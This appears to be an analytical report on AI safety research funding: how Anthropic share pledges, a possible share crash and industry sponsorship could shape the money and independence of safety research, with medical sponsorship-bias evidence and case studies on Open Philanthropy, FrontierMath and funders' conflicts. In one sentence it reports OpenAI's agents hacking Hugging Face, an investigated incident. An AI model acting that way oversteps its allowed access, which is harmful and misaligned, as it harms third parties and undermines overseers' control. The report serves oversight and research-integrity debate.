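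A rough estimate for the Anthropic money needs four numbers. Let V be the value of the promised shares, h the part that donors actually give, s the share of those gifts that goes to safety research, and T the number of years over which the money reaches researchers. The average sum per year is:

V × h × s ÷ T

At the price on 23 November, V was about $262 billion. The other values in this table are invented, since nobody knows them.

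| Case | h | s | T | Safety research per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% | 1% | 20 years | $40 million |
| Middle | 60% | 5% | 10 years | $790 million |
| Hopeful | 90% | 15% | 10 years | $3.5 billion |

The hopeful result is about 90 times the cautious one. It would nearly triple the philanthropic money expected for 2026, while the cautious result would barely change it. The share that goes to safety research affects the result most, and it is also the number that researchers and donor advisers have the best chance of changing. They will compete with advocates for other causes. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired many effective altruists, hopes the new donors will concentrate on extreme poverty, and animal charities are already talking to Anthropic staff.

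### What happens if AI shares fall

If Anthropic's shares suffered the 80% crash that Austin Chen asked funders to consider, its promises would shrink as follows, in billions of dollars.

| Promise | At the listing price ($83) | On 23 November ($87.64) | After an 80% fall ($17.53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 70 | 74 | 15 |
| Employees' shares | 20 | 21 | 4 |
| Company match | 46 | 49 | 10 |
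| Founders' pledge | 112 | 118 | 24 |
| **Total** | **248** | **262** | **53** |

Even $53 billion would be a lot of money for a field this small. But people who had just lost four-fifths of their wealth might also give away a smaller proportion of the rest, and the founders could revoke their pledges. In the middle case above, the fall in price alone would cut the yearly sum from $790 million to about $160 million. If donors also halved the proportion they gave, it would drop to $80 million.

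The Public Benefit Fund is more sensitive than the other promises to a rise in Anthropic's value. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported is the listing price. The first increase would come at $124.50 a share, when the original shares would be worth about $105 billion. Another 2% would add roughly $42 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund's value.

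Existing funders would also lose money in the same crash. Good Ventures' money comes mainly from Facebook, now Meta, which is investing heavily in AI. Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that they moved that stake into a nonprofit last year. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Together, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the OpenAI Foundation account for about 70% of the philanthropic money expected for 2026, and all three rely at least partly on companies that investors value for their AI.

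These shares do not always move together. On 23 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose by about 6% when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4%. But one day's trading is weak evidence of how they would move in a crash. Moskovitz's and Bankman-Fried's fortunes both shrank in 2022, although Moskovitz's came mainly from Facebook and Bankman-Fried's from cryptocurrency.

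Funders have also begun to spend in anticipation of the new money. In July Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to global health charities, to $1 billion because it expected much more funding for such work. Berger said Coefficient might grow a lot, partly to spend faster in response to the same trends. Spending faster makes sense if other donors are about to arrive, because money achieves more while a field is still short of it. If they don't arrive, organisations that have expanded will need new funders when their existing ones have less left to give.

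Stan uses Redwood Research to show what this could mean for independent scrutiny. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate. Redwood depended on grants from Coefficient, so philanthropy had paid to develop the expertise OpenAI needed for the investigation.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. Redwood is fairly safe for now, since its two-year grant would last through the first part of a crash if Coefficient kept paying, but it would have difficulty when the grant came up for renewal. A new group that had hired staff in the hope of gifts from Anthropic employees would be in trouble much sooner.

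One argument for donors keeping their AI shares despite the risk is that the shares will probably rise if AI advances faster than expected, giving donors more to spend when safety research is most urgent. If progress stalls, they will have less money, but the research will also be less urgent. However, shares can fall for other reasons. Competition could destroy companies' profits while their models keep improving, or a serious accident could frighten investors just when governments and the public want more research.

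Donors can reduce the danger by selling some shares when the lockup ends and holding the proceeds in cash or diversified investments. They can also pay for several years of research in advance. With two years' salaries in the bank, a grantee can survive a bad market that might force it to dismiss staff if it had only a pledge of shares. Funders with other sources of wealth would also help. The Astralis Foundation, for instance, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees and draws on more than a dozen donors, but it hoped to raise only about a tenth as much in 2026 as Coefficient planned to give.

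## Studies of sponsorship: whether the payer shapes the findings

Much of the money for AI safety research now comes from companies that sell AI, or from people who own shares in them. Drug companies have similarly paid for most trials of their own products for decades, and medical researchers have measured how much sponsored studies differ from independent ones.

### The evidence from medicine

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and three co-authors, 2017) is the standard summary. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

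| What they compared | Papers pooled | Risk ratio (likely range) |
|---|---|---|
| Results that favour the product | 25 | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) |
| Conclusions that favour the product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The range for harms is too wide to show a difference in either direction.

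The usual signs of a weak study did not explain the gap. Random assignment and follow-up of patients were about as good in sponsored studies as in others, and blinding (hiding who was getting which treatment) was better. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, so some of the bias probably entered when the authors wrote up their findings.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals but had different sponsors, so the results can't be explained by companies simply testing better drugs. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

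Most of that gap arose because some trials were never published. It shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, while differences in dose, length and patients explained little. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other rules and habits changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

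A sponsor that shares the cost may have less influence. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) found that 92% of trials funded only by companies favoured the company's treatment, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The two groups may have tested different kinds of treatment, so funding may not explain the whole difference.

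Company funding does not always lead studies to report larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger effects in the studies without company sponsorship. The company-sponsored studies still reached favourable conclusions slightly more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though this could be chance.

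One likely reason is that a company about to pay for human trials needs to know whether its drug works, while an academic gains from publishing a large effect. Similar incentives may apply in AI. A developer has good reason to want accurate tests before it releases a model and flattering results afterwards, and an independent safety researcher may win attention with an alarming finding.

### How a payer could bias AI safety research

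According to Medical Xpress (2017), the Cochrane authors think a sponsor can influence a study at several points, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can influence research in similar ways. The table gives an AI safety equivalent for each point.

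| Route | Example from another field | Equivalent in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Coca-Cola funded research on inactivity as a cause of obesity | Funding work on malicious users rather than on faults in the model |
| Choice of researcher | Soda companies funded scientists whose reviews found no clear link between sugar and obesity | Funding people who already share the payer's view of how dangerous AI is |
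| Design | Short breaks from social media, which may miss harm that builds up over years | Too few attempts to find a dangerous ability |
| Publication | Drug companies left unfavourable trials unpublished | A company decides which papers on its own models may appear |
| Interpretation | Conclusions that go beyond a trial's results | Calling a model safe because one set of tests found no danger |
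| Self-censorship | Meta's lawyers advised researchers not to collect some data on children, according to whistleblowers | Avoiding criticism of a company whose models, grants or jobs a researcher needs |

All six routes exist in AI safety, but not every payer can use all of them. Only a company can block a paper about its own unreleased model. Any funder can choose researchers who already agree with it, which can bias a field even if nobody falsifies anything. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the corporate version "industrial selection". A company funds scientists whose honest methods happen to suit its interests, those scientists publish more and win promotion, and their methods become normal. A donor convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe could use the same process to push a field in the opposite direction.

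Influence through study design is the hardest kind to detect, because each choice can be reasonable on its own. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two studies of Facebook. In one, Meta's own researchers used a lenient statistical threshold to look for benefits to well-being. In the other, researchers working with Meta found that people who left the platform before the 2020 election voted for Donald Trump slightly less often. That effect would have been significant under the lenient threshold, but the researchers applied a stricter test because they had checked many outcomes, and reported no significant effect.

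Safety testers face a similar choice when they decide how many times to try a task. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success (0.98¹⁰). With 200 attempts, that chance falls to about 2%. A tester on a tight budget from the developer might choose ten attempts without meaning to mislead anyone.

There is direct evidence that technology companies have influenced what their staff publish. In 2020 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Google told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone". The same year Google asked Timnit Gebru, who then co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name from it. She says Google fired her over the dispute, while Google says it accepted her resignation. These cases don't establish how often companies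 interfere.

### What studies of AI research have measured

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which spent hundreds of millions of dollars on university research while hiding what it knew about smoking. They looked up the funding of computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. Including student funding and past jobs raised the number to 32.

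The funding of another 16 ethics researchers was unknown, so the true share with direct funding could be from 39% to 71%. Researchers counted as funded even if they had received only a single small award years earlier. The share was also 58% among all AI researchers at these universities (48 of 83), which suggests that companies were funding AI in general rather than targeting its critics. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant to distort research, and they did not test whether funded researchers reached different conclusions.

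In a 2023 *Science* paper, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's control over people and equipment. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. These figures explain why academics depend on companies, but they don't measure whether company research is less accurate.

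*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding. Company funding may bring papers more attention, or companies may simply fund good researchers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three papers on natural language processing, but took no position on whether the conflicts do harm.

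Strauss and colleagues come closest to comparing company and independent safety research, but they compare topics rather than findings. In their sample, universities wrote 2.3 papers on generative AI for every company paper. The ratio was nearly seven to one for misinformation (53 papers against 8), nearly six to one for medical uses (53 against 9), and close to even for factual and coding errors (28 against 24). Companies were evidently willing to write about faults in their products when customers would pay to have them fixed, as the economic argument predicts.

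The most detailed recent study is about social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X.

About half of the papers (49%) had such a tie, but only 20% revealed one to readers. Editors and some reviewers also had ties. Counting those, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that at most one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors or reviewers. Their definition of a tie is broad and includes co-writing a single paper with a Meta employee. But the study must have missed many ties, because public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding that editors listed on their own CVs.

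Papers with industry ties were more likely than other papers to study why people share false news, and less likely to study how platforms shape what people see. This focus fits a company's interest in blaming users for the harm. But the study cannot show whether the money changed researchers' interests or went to people who already had them.

This work documents ties, attention and choice of topic. It does not show whether company money has changed findings about AI safety, and nobody appears to have tested this properly. Researchers could copy Oostrom's design by collecting cases in which a developer and an independent team gave the same model the same test, including unpublished results, and counting how often the developer's result made the model look safer. Government institutes that test models before release may already have much of the data.

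### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in three yearly payments of $10 million. Each payment nearly matched AI Impacts' guess at what the whole field would spend that year. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee its safety work.

The grant announcement, which OpenAI's staff had reviewed before publication, disclosed several personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

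Open Philanthropy justified its grant to OpenAI mainly by the influence it would gain over an important organisation, rather than by the research the money would buy. Critics later called for outsiders to re-examine the decision, because the people closest to it had personal reasons to favour OpenAI. According to a later account, based on messages from the time and a conversation with Karnofsky, OpenAI would have existed without the grant but would probably have needed to raise money sooner.

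The ties probably both biased Open Philanthropy's judgement of OpenAI and gave it better information than an outsider could get. This case concerns the choice of recipient rather than a research finding. Disclosure let outsiders debate that choice, but only after Open Philanthropy had made it.

Five months later, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such ties by default and removed most of its earlier disclosures. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as a reason. This is a fair concern, since few people want a foundation to publish who they live with. But readers of the grants database now cannot tell whether a grant's investigator is a close friend of the person who received the money. A funder could protect privacy by publishing only that a tie existed and that someone without such a tie had approved the grant.

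### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI, the research group that Coefficient Giving now supports, published FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not add a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support until around the time of that announcement.

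In January 2025 it also emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known OpenAI was involved.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back for independent checks. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used the problems to develop o3.

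When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated.

FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, but companies and governments use similar tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. There is no evidence that OpenAI's money made the problems easier or changed a score. The harm came from the secrecy, because people who thought the December result was independent had no reason to discount it. Contributors also lost the chance to turn down work that a leading AI company was paying for.

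### Safety funders with Anthropic shares

Anthropic announced its first large investment round, worth $124 million, in May 2021. Besides Tallinn and Moskovitz, the investors included Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which has since become Macroscopic. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic together account for about 64% of the philanthropic money expected for 2026.

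These investments were public from the start, but the announcement does not show who still holds shares. Current shareholders could lose money if researchers found a serious fault in Anthropic's models, or if a government limited the size of training runs.

Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer profit personally from their stake in Anthropic, which is now in a nonprofit, but the sum they have to give away may still rise and fall with the company's share price. Tallinn, another investor, told the news site Semafor in 2023 that he welcomed Anthropic's focus on safety but worried that such companies added to the spread of the technology. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, his funding priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Several of these could make Anthropic less valuable, so his shares do not seem to determine what he funds.

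Researchers can have the same conflict on a smaller scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, notes that many leading experts own shares in the companies they might have to assess. Suppose a former Anthropic employee now earns $150,000 at a safety nonprofit and still owns $2 million in shares. If their report cut the share price by 5%, they would lose $100,000, two-thirds of a year's salary. Nobody publishes how many grantees are in this position.

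Anthropic's trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and safety funders could ask evaluators to meet a similar standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of interests, waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on the other services an auditor may sell to a client.

### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | What it closes | What it leaves open |
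|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No route fully, but readers can discount a result | Missing studies, and the choice of topics and researchers |
| Registering tests in advance | Most selective publication and some biased design | The choice of question, and tests that nobody starts |
| Refusing company money | Pressure through company grants | Donors' own beliefs, and dependence on companies for access |
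| Pooled funds with independent review | The payer's choice of researcher | Topics the payers agreed on, and reviewers' own ties |
| Several funders for each organisation | One funder's power to close it by leaving | Beliefs or investments that the funders share |
| Giving away shares | Profit from companies the funder supports | Other holdings, and the wish to see one's own choices succeed |

Disclosure takes little effort, but it relies on people complying. In the social media study, 42% of the papers that declared no competing interests still had ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives an example closer to AI safety. Five of the seventeen authors on a policy article, including a Meta vice president and co-founders of several AI firms, did not disclose their links to companies that regulation might affect. Abdalla and Abdalla go beyond disclosure and argue that people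 who study the effects of technology on society should be financially independent of the companies, while purely technical researchers could still take company money.

Registration would suit tests for dangerous abilities. Before starting, a team would publicly name the model, the tasks, the number of attempts and the result that would count as a warning. A company could not then quietly drop a test that went badly. Plans would need frequent updates because models change fast, and a registry should date each change so that readers can see whether it came before the first results.

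The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its funding. Its published rule does not mention outside investors in AI companies, so a donor with a large holding might still qualify. Astralis does not accept unsolicited applications, so its staff choose which researchers to fund.

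Pooled funds, such as the British Alignment Project, let companies contribute money without choosing who receives the grants. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for safety tests, in which companies would have to pay for evaluations but could not choose the evaluator. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to judge, so a company could not pass by withholding information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also recommends that evaluators have full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on the result.

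These rules mainly address money. *Key Institutional Considerations* acknowledges that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. A reviewer who has argued for years that AI will probably kill everyone, or that the danger is a fantasy, may find it hard to judge a study fairly even if they own no shares. Including reviewers from both sides on a panel would help more than a longer disclosure form.

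FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for weaknesses, has several funders. In January 2026, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* named five main supporters and presented the mix as a way to keep the nonprofit's research independent. But the announcement does not include how much each one gave. If one gave 80%, losing that funder would still put FAR.AI in serious trouble, especially as it planned to double its research staff to more than 30.

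The five supporters are also not fully independent of one another. Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all have links to people who invested in Anthropic's first large round. The AI Safety Fund gets much of its money from AI companies, including Anthropic. Only the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, has no obvious financial connection, though it has relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. A fall in AI shares, or a shared dislike of some line of research, could therefore affect several funders at once. These links don't show that any of the funders has put pressure on FAR.AI.

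### Coefficient Giving's rule on shares

Coefficient Giving also invests in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, it would give any shares it received to a charity that provides mosquito nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures would then keep a financial interest in the companies. The aim is to keep Coefficient's funding of AI policy independent.

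Without the rule, Coefficient could own part of a company that sells safety tests while also funding campaigners for a law requiring such tests. But the rule covers only the shares Coefficient receives from its own investments, not the rest of the fortune that pays for most of its work, including any wealth that depends on Meta or Anthropic.

Coefficient may still benefit indirectly. It has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, and made its largest grant yet to the charity in August 2026. Suppose the donated shares eventually raise $100 million, and Coefficient responds by giving the charity $40 million less in cash. The success of its investments would then have freed $40 million for other causes. Coefficient could avoid this by promising that the shares would not reduce its other gifts to the charity. Even then, staff would want the companies they chose to succeed, as grantmakers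 do with any project they have backed.

### What refusing company money costs

Researchers who refuse company money may lose access to unreleased models and user data, which can make their work worse. Several experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted that industry research was neutral, but the study also stresses the value of companies' data and talent. One interviewee wanted companies to adopt more academic standards rather than leave the work to others. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that critical research is nearly impossible when companies treat their systems as trade secrets, and that academics may have to accept a conflict of interest to do such research.

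Company money may also help up to a point. Bosten and Kleinberg cite research from other fields that linked industry funding to higher output, but the benefit disappeared once funding passed a certain level. Most studies of company ties would count a university group that gets a tenth of its budget from a company the same way as one that gets nine-tenths, although the two groups are in very different positions.

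Companies could give researchers access without funding them. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved researchers samples of data on how people use their systems, with deeper access for accredited auditors and legal protection for both. Philanthropists or governments could then pay for the research. Unless a law requires access, however, a company can withdraw it as easily as a grant. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded but still depended on companies for access, and it gave up asking for their model weights.

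How much a group gives up by refusing company money therefore depends on its work. A group that develops theory or studies models anyone can download loses little except scale. A group that tests unreleased models needs the developer's cooperation no matter who pays its staff, so its most important protection is a written right to publish its findings and disclose who paid for the work.
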